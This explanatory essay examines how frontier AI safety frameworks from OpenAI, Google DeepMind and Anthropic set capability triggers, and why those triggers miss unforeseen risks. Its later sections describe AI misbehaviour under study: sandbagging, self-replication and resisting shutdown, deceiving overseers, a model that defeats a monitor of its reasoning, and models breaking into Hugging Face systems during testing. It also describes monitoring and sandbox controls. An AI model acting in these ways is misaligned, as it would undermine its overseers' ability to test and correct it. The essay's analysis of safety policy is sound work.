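# AI risks that safety triggers fail to anticipate

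## What a capability trigger must know in advance

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish policies, usually called frontier safety frameworks, on how they test those models for severe risks and respond to the risks they find. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. By December 2025, twelve developers had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR. Nine of the twelve frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability in a particular area at which the developer must add safeguards. The most common areas are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

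A capability trigger is the "if" half of an if-then commitment. If a model reaches a specified capability threshold, the safeguards named in the commitment must be in place, and the developer delays if they are not. This lets a company keep building while a danger is still hypothetical, but someone has to describe the danger before the trigger can exist.

### The weapons adviser

Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the idea in 2023, explained it in a primer that the Carnegie Endowment published in September 2024. His example is a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make such a weapon, and even fewer also want to make one. A model that gave the expertise to anyone who asked could make that smaller group much larger.

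Karnofsky sets the threshold, which he calls a tripwire, at the point where the model's advice could give a malicious actor a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In his notes, the actor has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise, and a "substantial chance" might be anything above 10 per cent. He does not specify exactly how much damage counts as catastrophic.

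This requires two safeguards. The developer may deploy the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice, even by "jailbreaking", which means using patterns of dialogue that get around the model's training to refuse. The developer must also store the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy the model or even keep it.

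The capability behind a trigger can be hard to test directly. Ideally, researchers would give determined novices the model and some basic equipment, tell them to make and release a weapon, and compare them with a control group. Since nobody can run that experiment, researchers can use laboratory tasks with a harmless pathogen instead. In 2024, most evaluators used even simpler tests, such as sets of questions about biology. Answering questions is strictly easier than advising a weapons project, so a model that fails these tests would probably fail at the project too, but a pass is much weaker evidence that the model would succeed.

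Capability triggers are appealing partly because people who disagree about when a model will reach the threshold, or whether one ever will, can sign the same commitment without having to estimate the probability.

### Four things the author has to know

To write the weapons trigger, Karnofsky needed to know which capability to worry about, how it would lead to harm, what test would detect it, and what level of it would matter.

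Someone has to think of a capability before a trigger can be set for it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe this as one of the fundamental limits of testing, since evaluators investigate only the capabilities they know to look for, and threat modelling (working out beforehand who could do what harm, and how) will likely miss some.

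Some developers base their triggers on causal paths to harm that they can identify in advance. Google DeepMind, as METR quotes it, derives its thresholds from "the main foreseeable paths through which a model could result in severe harm". OpenAI tracks a risk area only if someone can identify a causal pathway from it to severe harm, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). That assessment scored OpenAI's risk modelling at 18 per cent and noted that the company does not publish the details of its risk models, so outsiders cannot check the paths even for the risks it tracks.

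Whoever writes a trigger has to forecast society as well as the model, because the harm a capability can do also depends on conditions outside the model. Karnofsky observes that tight enough control of DNA synthesis and other key materials could make these weapons infeasible even for someone with expert advice, in which case the same capability would matter much less. But Toby Shevlane and colleagues warned in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) that civilisation might turn out less resilient to powerful AI than people expected.

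A capability test gives only a lower bound on a model's ability, which can be much greater than the result suggests. Barnett and Thiergart recount that OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 per cent of buffer overflow vulnerabilities, a common kind of memory bug, on the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark. Researchers working on a framework called Project Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with tools and structures its work. It exploited 71 per cent at the first attempt and 100 per cent with several attempts.

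Finally, the level has to leave the developer time to act. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware, and aimed for a sixfold safety margin below the level of real concern. Such a margin depends on the assumption that milder warning signs appear before the dangerous ability does. Barnett and Thiergart think this assumption is poorly supported, because a common cause could produce both at the same time.

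### Four ways past the list

When an author lacks one of these pieces of knowledge, a hazard can get past the list. It can do so in four ways:

- The hazard has no name. Barnett and Thiergart imagine a language model that has learned from genomic data as well as text, and that spots biological threats human experts miss.
- The hazard comes from a combination. A model might pass its tests and later use as tools other models that did not exist at the time, a possibility Shevlane and colleagues raised in 2023.
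- The hazard comes from the deployment context: who uses the model, through what product, with what tools, audience and scale. A model that drafts persuasive letters does little harm on one charity's computer and might do a good deal inside a service that sends ten million of them a day.
- The hazard falls below the severity bar, the amount of harm under which a framework does not apply. Fraud that takes a modest sum from each of many victims is an example.

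A list of triggers can include every component skill of a dangerous task and still miss a model that combines them. Barnett and Thiergart describe a model that is partially competent at several of these skills. Such a model might pick up what it lacks through in-context learning, using material in its prompt without any retraining. It could then be capable of the whole task even though the result of each component test was reassuring.

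Capability triggers miss risks from deployment context for a different reason. A capability threshold describes the model, and the model is the same on the charity's computer and inside the mass-mailing service. An evaluator can't predict from the model's writing ability, however carefully measured, which of these uses a customer will choose.

The severity bar, unlike the other three, is a deliberate choice. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) looks for threats with a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe that costs society more than $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of one that costs more than $10 billion. He gives fraud as an example of what such a bar excludes, because early incidents might push banks to improve detection, perhaps with the same AI, before the losses grew too large. That is plausible for banks, which notice missing money and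 have reason to prevent further losses, but less plausible for harms that no institution is responsible for tracking. A dollar threshold can also miss damage spread across many people. A scheme that took $1,000 from each of five million people would cost $5 billion, which is below both of Karnofsky's figures.

### Three senses of "unforeseen"

After a harm, people often say that nobody foresaw it. They may mean that some people knew of the hazard but the list omitted it, that nobody knew of it at the time, or that nobody could have known.

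Decision-makers can miss a risk that scientists already know about, or one that nobody has discovered yet. *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson's philosophical study of decisions in which people overlook relevant possibilities, gives examples of both from the history of climate science. When Iceland's first hydropower plant was built in 1904, scientists had already discovered that human activity could warm the climate, but the country's decision-makers were unaware of this, and it played no part in their choice between hydropower and imported coal. Early industrialists could not have learned about a global greenhouse effect from the science of their day. Steele and Stefánsson add that humanity may never become aware of some possibilities.

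Wider consultation can catch a hazard that somebody already knows about, so it is fair to ask why a developer did not consult. If nobody knows about the hazard yet, only research or experiment might find it before it does damage. If the hazard is unknowable, neither works, and the only option left is to take precautions that do not depend on identifying it. Someone writing a list of hazards cannot tell at the time whether research would fill a given gap or nothing would.

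Hindsight makes it hard to tell whether a hazard was known beforehand. Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016), in *Unknowns, Black Swans and Keynesian Uncertainty*, quote Nassim Taleb's definition of a "Black Swan", part of which is that people concoct explanations afterwards that make the event look predictable. Showing that a hazard was known and left off therefore requires a warning written down before the harm.

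### Why probability gives no price for a missing hazard

A prudent developer could try to account for surprises by setting aside some probability for them, but separating two kinds of ignorance shows why this is difficult.

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot, which economists now call Knightian uncertainty. If-then commitments work fairly well under Knightian uncertainty, because a conditional promise requires a description of the danger but not an estimate of its probability. Karnofsky, for example, proposes a trigger for AI-assisted cyber operations even though he says the damage from them is hard to estimate.

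*On the state-space model of unawareness* (2023) sets out the standard definition, under which a person is unaware of an event when she does not know it and does not know that she does not know it. Faulkner and colleagues illustrate this with roulette. A European wheel has pockets numbered 1 to 36 and a single 0, and an American wheel adds a 00. A gambler who has only ever heard of the European wheel sits down at an American table and gives each of her 37 outcomes a probability of 1/37. These add up to one, which leaves nothing for 00, whose true chance is 1/38. She left 00 out because she has never thought of it, not because she judged it unlikely.

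The same thing happens in the ordinary formula for a rational choice, where the expected value of an action $a$ is

$$EU(a) = \sum_{s} P(s)\,U(a,s)$$

To calculate an action's expected value, one multiplies the probability of each listed state of the world $s$ by the value of the action's outcome in that state, then adds up the results. A state that nobody listed has no assigned probability or value, so the sum leaves it out, however terrible it would be.

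Leaving a hazard off the list affects the choice of triggers because, under Karnofsky's own criterion, safeguards are in principle worth having if they reduce expected damages by more than they cost. That calculation counts the expected damage from an unlisted hazard as zero, so a safeguard that protected only against unlisted hazards would appear not to be worth having.

Steele and Stefánsson reject adding a line for "anything else" as a general model of unawareness, arguing that nobody can conceive of all the other ways the world might be. They do accept a more modest version, in which a person suspects that she has left something out and plans for her awareness to grow. An AI developer can be in that position, but cannot work out from the suspicion alone what to test for or at what level to stop.

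Economists have also disputed whether standard models can represent an unaware person. According to *How is non-knowledge represented in economic theory?* (2012), a 1998 theorem by Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini seems to show that they cannot. Given three axioms and either of two common assumptions about knowledge, the person in the model either is never unaware of anything or, if she is unaware of anything, knows nothing at all. Fritz and Lederman argue in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) that the theorem does not establish this, and that standard models may suit two of the three notions of awareness they distinguish. This dispute is about how a modeller who sees every possibility should describe someone who does not, so it does not help the person whose list of possibilities is incomplete.

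### What Karnofsky concedes

Karnofsky acknowledges in his Carnegie Endowment primer that the risks now getting attention may not be the most important ones, and that "risks that no one has thought of yet" might matter more. He also says that if-then commitments are poorly suited to some harms, particularly those that build up over many small incidents, which people may handle better by noticing and reacting. OpenAI had already stated in December 2023 that its own list of risks was incomplete.

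The December paper offers six candidate triggers and calls itself a sketch. Karnofsky writes that it "is not exhaustive" and names some of what he left out, including AI that helps a would-be terrorist with strategy instead of laboratory work, automated research in robotics or surveillance, and the evasion of oversight. These are known hazards that are missing from a list, and he asks for a formal exercise to map all plausible threats. He admits, too, that in no case had the threat modelling behind his six reached the stage of an in-depth public report. And he mostly confined himself to abilities that at least some humans have, so as to avoid entirely speculative scenarios. The restriction keeps the list manageable, at the price of excluding most dangers that only a superhuman system could pose. (Karnofsky discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has financial exposure to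 Anthropic and OpenAI through her.)

He has two partial answers. The first is that one of his six triggers, for AI that can automate AI research, also serves as a general warning. Progress might then speed up so much that many hard-to-predict risks would arrive quickly, so he suggests preparing for a wide variety of risks, including speculative ones, before that point. The second is that different threats often call for the same safeguards. If a developer adopts strong security for model weights because of biological weapons, that security would plausibly also help against dangers no one has foreseen.

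That second answer seems right for any hazard that begins with a stolen model, but it doesn't apply to a hazard that begins with the developer's own product working as intended for paying customers. If a developer has tied its safeguards to triggers, it may not apply even the useful ones until a model crosses the threshold for a listed danger.

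## OpenAI's process for unknown risks, 2023 to 2026

In its first frontier safety framework, OpenAI promised to keep searching for catastrophic risks that it had not listed. Sixteen months later it published a second version without that promise, and in August 2026 it told reporters that it was rewriting the framework again.

### The 2023 framework

OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* on 18 December 2023. It had four tracked categories, which are risk areas that a developer names, tests for and ties to thresholds. The categories were cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, which included a model's ability to copy itself, survive on its own and do AI research.

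OpenAI (2023) described four levels of risk for each category: low, medium, high and critical. In cybersecurity, for example, a model was medium risk if it made attackers more than about twice as fast at key tasks, and high risk if it could develop valuable exploits against well-defended targets without human help. OpenAI would release a model only if its risk with safeguards in place was medium or below, and would keep developing it only if that risk was high or below.

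OpenAI admitted that the list was "almost certainly not exhaustive" and made the search for unknown unknowns, hazards that the list's writers had not thought of, one of the framework's five main elements. Its Preparedness team was to do this by following new research and watching how people misused OpenAI's models. When the team found a new kind of catastrophic risk, it was to argue for a new category and send its argument, with the evidence for and against, to a Safety Advisory Group drawn from across the company. OpenAI's leadership would then decide, and the board could overrule it. The team also had to send a monthly report to the advisory group, the leadership and the board, and it could ask for a faster decision if a severe risk developed quickly.

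OpenAI thought four categories might be enough to start with because it had looked for the "minimal set of 'tripwires'" that any catastrophe its staff could reasonably envision would have to set off. If such a set exists, nobody has to list every catastrophe. Suppose a model could help someone sabotage a country's water supply, a scenario OpenAI did not describe. The saboteur would probably have to break into control systems, which would set off the cybersecurity tripwire.

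This lets a short list cover more than it names, but OpenAI could check the list only against catastrophes its staff could imagine. OpenAI also assigned risk levels to each category separately. It acknowledged that the categories were likely to interact, but its rules allowed it to release a model rated medium in all four, regardless of what the four abilities might do together.

OpenAI searched for unknown unknowns but defined no risk levels for them, so a suspicion that something was missing could not hold up a release. It could lead to a new category, but only after someone identified the risk.

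### Three tracked categories and five research categories

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, has three tracked categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and now handles it through usage policies and investigations of misuse.

OpenAI also cut the four levels to two, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A Critical model creates a new route to severe harm with no ready precedent, and OpenAI must have safeguards while it is still developing the model.

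Five research categories cover abilities that might lead to severe harm but do not qualify for tracking:

- Long-range autonomy: carrying out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.
- Sandbagging: performing differently in safety tests than in real use, so that the results mislead.
- Autonomous replication and adaptation: surviving, copying itself, gathering resources and resisting shutdown.
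- Undermining safeguards: for example, deceiving the people who oversee the model or planting flaws in the code that restrains it.
- Nuclear and radiological: helping someone create such a threat.

OpenAI promises to research these risks and lists a "potential response" to each. For autonomous replication, that response is to make it a tracked category. OpenAI says its threat models for replication and long-range autonomy are not yet mature enough for tracking. Leaving these risks untracked gives the least understood risks the weakest protection, though it may be a sensible way to ration testing.

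### How a slow hazard fails the entry criteria

A risk must meet five criteria to become a tracked category. Suppose, for example, that hospitals around the world let a general-purpose model read their scans. The model reads them well, so doctors get less practice, and over ten years they become worse at catching the tumours it misses. This causes 500 extra deaths a year, spread over thousands of hospitals.

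1. Plausible: OpenAI must be able to identify a causal pathway from the capability to severe harm. The hazard passes, because the pathway runs from less practice to worse checking to missed tumours.
2. Measurable: OpenAI must be able to build or adopt capability tests that closely track the potential for harm. The hazard fails. A test of the model shows how well it reads scans, while the harm depends on how well doctors read them without it. The model's score could rise every year as the doctors got worse.
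3. Severe: in a footnote, OpenAI sets the bar at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. One year of the hazard falls well short, but ten years bring 5,000 deaths. The footnote gives no time period and no rule for adding up separate deaths, so the hazard could pass or fail.
4. Net new: the outcome must be one that nobody could bring about on that scale, or at that cost, with the tools of around 2021 and no frontier AI. Hospitals had scan-reading software by then, but they did not all lean on one system in this way. The hazard probably passes.
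5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people must feel the harm immediately, or it must be inevitable because no feasible remedy exists. The hazard fails. The deaths come one at a time, and hospitals could retrain their doctors once they noticed the problem.

A risk has to meet all five, so this one drops out at the second criterion and would drop out again at the fifth.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, criticised the new version at length in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, but he accepts part of the reasoning behind the fifth criterion, which he traces to Meta. He agrees that being able to deal with a harm after it starts is a good reason to leave it out. In the hospital case, a remedy exists, but nobody may think to use it for years, because the people who could notice that doctors are missing more tumours are the doctors themselves.

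OpenAI could still make the hazard a research category, since a capability qualifies if it might cause or contribute to severe harm. But someone would have to propose it, and the five existing categories all concern what a model can do or tends to do, not what happens to its users' skills.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, would probably miss the hazard too. Its threshold is much lower, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but counts only harm from a single incident. The document covers "foreseeable and material risks" in four categories: cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI (2026) said when it published the document in May 2026 that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

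### What became of the search

The 2025 framework has no process for finding unknown categories of risk. It assigns no team to look for them, and it drops the monthly report.

OpenAI did not announce that it had ended its search for unknown risks. The framework's twelve-entry change log covers the removal of persuasion and of the low and medium levels, and even a lower priority for safety drills, but not this change. The accompanying announcement, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), does not mention it either.

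OpenAI can still add categories. It chooses them through what it calls a holistic risk assessment, which draws on its own research and, where appropriate, on academics, outside experts and the US government. It reviews the tracked categories periodically, or when it learns something significant, and the whole framework at least once a year. An outside expert who noticed the hospital problem could bring it to OpenAI. But a yearly review is a weak substitute for the 2023 arrangement, in which a named team had a standing duty to look for such problems and report every month.

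In the second version, OpenAI also replaced its admission that the list was incomplete with an opening statement that it believes only "a limited number of AI capabilities" could pose new risks of severe harm. Both statements could be true, since a limited number may still be more than three, but the newer one gives readers much less reason to expect unforeseen risks.

Even within a tracked category, OpenAI's safeguards have to address only "all plausible known vectors" of severe harm. If someone finds a new way to use a model's biological knowledge to make a weapon, OpenAI's evidence of safety may not cover that method, even though it falls within a tracked category.

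Of the categories OpenAI tracks, self-improvement comes closest to guarding against unknown risks. OpenAI warns that a major acceleration in AI research could produce new risks faster than its oversight could identify them. Karnofsky proposed his trigger on automated AI research partly for this reason. But OpenAI's version gives little warning. At the High threshold, it requires only tighter security. One of the two signs of the Critical threshold is that a model produces a generation's worth of improvement in about four weeks, a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. Mowshowitz points out that at least three more generations would arrive before anyone could confirm this. The other sign, a superhuman research agent, could appear sooner, but he thinks that bar is also far too high.

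### The case for a short list

Mowshowitz mainly objects to the principle behind the criteria. He thinks that "only defend against moves I can lay out in detail" is a doomed approach, especially for models that can act and copy themselves without supervision, because a sufficiently capable system might find a move nobody had described. He also thinks that revising the framework once a risk becomes known is completely different from treating unknown unknowns as a threat in advance.

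He had tried the second approach himself in his analysis of the 2023 framework, where he rated GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, from 1 (low) to 4 (critical) on the four tracked categories and on unknown unknowns. He gave unknown unknowns about 2.2, the highest of the five ratings. A developer using this approach could hold back a model without naming the danger, which OpenAI's 2023 rules did not provide for. But the 2.2 was not based on a test, and another careful reader could have chosen 1.5 or 3, so a company under pressure to release could easily argue for the lower number.

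Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety commitments, took the opposite view in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. He was glad that OpenAI had removed the item on unknown unknowns, because it "never made sense and OpenAI ignored it". He gives no evidence that OpenAI ignored it, but he says the company also ignored two other promises from 2023: to have independent auditors check its evaluations, and to test versions of its models that it had fine-tuned (trained further) for misuse. If OpenAI did ignore the item on unknown unknowns, removing it changed little inside the company and made the document more honest.

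There are also practical arguments for a short list. OpenAI tests for every tracked category at each major release, and it was releasing models more often by 2025, so each added category meant more testing. Outsiders can also check a threshold more easily than a promise to keep looking for new risks. And the framework was never OpenAI's only protection. Sandhini Agarwal, a safety researcher at the company, told Axios in *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* that the framework was meant to focus on catastrophic risks and was "not the be-all, end-all of safety at OpenAI".

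These are good reasons not to score unknown unknowns, but weaker reasons to stop looking for them. A company can keep a short list of tests and also pay someone to look for risks missing from it. OpenAI's written plans in 2023 included both. It could have answered the complaint about checking by publishing the risks the team considered and why it accepted or rejected each one.

The research categories have a similar weakness. Stein-Perlman found it unclear whether or when OpenAI would measure them, and OpenAI's promise to publish test results covers only the tracked categories.

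### Beyond the framework in 2026

When OpenAI wrote the 2025 version, it had not yet decided what safeguards a Critical model would need. It expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. It would halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified those safeguards.

On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model. It had not updated the framework. During testing in July, OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

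In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, OpenAI wrote that it needed a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". It had paused reinforcement learning, which trains models using rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Many Astra workloads had also stopped, while others continued under stricter isolation that OpenAI had defined in the preceding weeks. OpenAI had listed cyberattack as a risk since 2023, but listing it early had not ensured that the safeguards were ready.

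Some of the new measures do not depend on the list. OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for every model at least as capable as one it calls Sol. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at each token (a piece of text) and pass anything worrying to automated investigators, which look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as running the monitored models.

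A monitor like this could catch a model causing harm in a way nobody had predicted, as long as the harm involved a kind of behaviour the monitor was built to detect. It would flag nothing in the hospitals, where the model reads scans exactly as its users ask.

OpenAI said in the same post that it would "evolve" the framework to bring these safeguards together and better reflect future models and the environments they operate in, but it gave no date. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, the company was already rewriting the document, which mostly dated from 2023. It does not appear to have published the new version by early December 2026, so the April 2025 version is the latest known.

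OpenAI may have dissolved its Preparedness team, which once had the job of searching for unknown risks. *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident*, an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents and hazards, reports that OpenAI did so after the Hugging Face breach and gave the team's duties to other groups. The evidence is thin, because AI generated the summary and the OECD does not present it as its own view. If the report is accurate, the testing may well continue elsewhere in the company, but OpenAI had already dropped the search for unknown risks from its framework.

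In *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November 2026, OpenAI described how it now handles a model in three stages: research, use by its own employees, and release to the public. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. In research, where OpenAI is least sure how a model will behave, it relies mainly on monitoring and on sandboxes, which are closed environments with no live internet access. In the later stages, OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment, meaning its tendency to behave as intended, and on controls in the surrounding system. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting.

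Reviewers consider part of the deployment context when they judge whether the protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and the access it will have. The 2025 framework already called for new tests after a significant change in how people could use a model, but those tests covered the same three categories. Reviewers at each stage could consider other risks if they think to ask about them. A sandbox requires less foresight because a model that cannot reach the internet cannot use it to cause any harm, including kinds the framework doesn't list, but this protection ends when the model is released to customers.

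In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, OpenAI proposed a different kind of trigger, based on industry-wide thresholds for general capability. At each threshold, developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before going further. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) connects the proposal to an essay published eight days earlier by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wanted developers to agree on shared measures of progress.

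The main measure would be perplexity, used alongside other evaluations. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. For a text of $N$ tokens,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token one chance in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and a better model has a lower number. To pass the first threshold, a developer would have to show that it could reliably monitor the model's behaviour.

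Developers can set a trigger like this without naming a hazard. If unknown dangers tend to grow with general ability, the trigger would make developers stop and strengthen their safeguards before those dangers appeared. But it would be hard to apply fairly, because perplexity depends on the text chosen and on how each model divides it into tokens. The trigger is still a proposal, and it would not address the harm in the hospitals, which grows as more doctors come to rely on the model, even if its perplexity never changes.

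## How often developers have added risk categories

OpenAI has revised its framework once since 2023 and now has one fewer tracked category. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have revised theirs more often, so their version histories are better evidence of how readily developers add risks to an existing list.

### Google DeepMind's four editions

The first edition of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, dated 17 May 2024, covered four risk domains: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity, and machine learning research and development. Each domain had one or two critical capability levels, the company's term for capability thresholds. For example, a model reached the autonomy level if it could acquire resources on its own and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware.

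Google DeepMind also named some risks it might add next, including AI systems that act against people, and chemical, radiological and nuclear threats. It added both in version 2.0, on 4 February 2025. It expanded the biosecurity category to cover CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) threats and wrote a new section on "deceptive alignment", which Google DeepMind (2025) defined as the risk that AI systems purposefully undermine human control.

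Deceptive alignment had two levels. A model reached level 1 if it understood its own situation and could evade basic oversight well enough that nobody could rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. The safeguard for this level was an automated monitor that reads the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. A model reached level 2 if nobody could rule out the danger even with this monitoring. For that level, the company offered only further research.

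Google DeepMind's accompanying announcement, *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), said that the framework's first edition had mostly covered misuse by people. The company did not know how likely deceptive abilities were to arise, but thought the field should prepare for them. The announcement did not mention that the company had removed the autonomy domain.

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) followed on 22 September 2025 and added harmful manipulation as a risk category. A model reaches the level for this category if people could misuse it to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the addition built on the company's own research into how generative AI manipulates people.

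The same edition weakened or narrowed other parts of the list. Google DeepMind renamed deceptive alignment "misalignment" and marked its two levels as illustrative, with no rules for accepting or rejecting a model that reached them. It also cut the cyber levels from two to one, removing the level that covered cheap, largely automated attacks on poorly defended organisations. The remaining level requires extra expected harm "at severe scale", so a model that automated thousands of small break-ins might have reached the old level without reaching the remaining one. Flynn and colleagues said they had sharpened the definitions to pick out the most critical threats.

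Some of the definitions became harder to check. In 2024, the lower threshold for AI research gave a threefold increase in the pace of algorithmic progress as an example. Version 2.0 gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress. Since version 3.0, the threshold has been progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", with no number.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework, published on 17 April 2026, merged misalignment with AI research. It was still the newest edition in late September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026). After four editions, the framework has four domains, the same number as in the first. Every edition has had seven levels in total.

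### Tracked capability levels

Two of the seven levels in version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) are a new kind, called tracked capability levels, which cover "significant but not severe" harm. One is for CBRN weapons. The other, for stealth and situational awareness, repeats the old level 1 of deceptive alignment almost word for word.

If tests showed that a model had reached the tracked level for weapons but not the critical level above it, Google DeepMind would develop safeguards, test them and estimate the remaining risk. An internal governance body would have to accept that risk before the company released the model outside Google. The framework requires a safety case and recommends a particular standard of security for the model's weights only at the critical level.

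For stealth and situational awareness, the company promises periodic assessments that include risky uses inside Google, such as automating its own AI research. It can accept a model without further safeguards against misuse of these abilities if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have the necessary propensities. The decision to forgo those safeguards is therefore only as reliable as the company's tests of the model's propensities.

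Version 3.1 therefore gave misalignment a working procedure but removed its level 2, which covered models that monitoring can't catch. That danger became more relevant within six months. In October 2026, Google DeepMind could not rule out that its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, was approaching the tracked level for stealth without safeguards, or the critical levels for cyberattack and biological weapons. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* summarised the company's finding that the model could often defeat a monitor of its reasoning when motivated to do so, though this made it worse at hard tasks.

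*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the new edition, welcomes the tracked levels but criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement. Google DeepMind gives no number for either "significant" or "severe" harm, so outsiders can't tell the two apart. The tracked levels cover less severe harms, but only in the four domains already on the list. Doctors losing their skill at reading scans, for example, would still fall outside those domains.

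### Anthropic's thresholds and risk reports

Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026. Version 2.0, from October 2024, added a threshold for models that could greatly accelerate AI research. It also turned an earlier threshold for autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself, into a checkpoint that only prompts further tests. Google DeepMind dropped its own autonomy level in February 2025, and OpenAI moved replication to its research categories in April 2025, so by then none of the three companies used replication as a trigger.

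Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of later changes to its policy. In March 2025, it added a weapons threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. It also split the AI research threshold into a lower one for models able to do entry-level research and a higher one for models able to speed up AI progress dramatically. Version 2.2, two months later, changed only which insiders the security standard had to guard against.

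In versions 2.0 to 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic listed cyber operations as an ability to investigate and test, but set no threshold for them. The thresholds in its log of later changes concern weapons and AI research.

The existing thresholds were becoming harder to apply. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold safety margin in its 2023 policy, because it could not confidently predict such margins with its techniques. By February 2026, the company was finding it increasingly hard to rule out that a model had crossed the lower AI research threshold, and the judgement was more subjective than it liked. Crossing that threshold would have obliged Anthropic to show how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but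 still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the policy. Version 3.0 introduced roadmaps of safety goals, along with Risk Reports that assess the risk from all the company's deployed models together. Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to keep the parts that had worked, improve the rest, and make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight claims about the first threat it covers, misalignment in high-stakes settings. Anthropic argues, for instance, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that severe, pervasive, undetected misalignment is very unlikely. It bases the latter claim on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of their alignment.

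Another of the eight claims is that "Threat modeling is sufficient". Critics can at least dispute this statement directly, which they can't do when a list of thresholds just omits a risk. But the claim covers only the ways misalignment could cause harm, and Anthropic spends about two pages on it in a chapter of more than sixty. Anthropic also lists ways the whole argument could fail, including a sudden change in a model's abilities or propensities as it grows.

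*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, found the reports valuable for transparency but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting. GovAI also worried that other developers would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Google DeepMind has since moved in a similar direction. For Argon, it added general assessments of loss of control and of how far AI had automated its research. Mowshowitz thinks such broad judgements work in a company with a strong safety culture but "utterly fail" in one that wants only the appearance of safety.

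Anthropic kept revising its policy after the rewrite. Version 3.1 clarified that the AI research threshold means a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities improve, not in researchers' productivity. Researchers writing code twice as fast would not cross the threshold if models improved only a fifth faster. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, request outside reviews of Risk Reports. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. The August report covers changes up to version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. It lists updates to existing thresholds but no new category.

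### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

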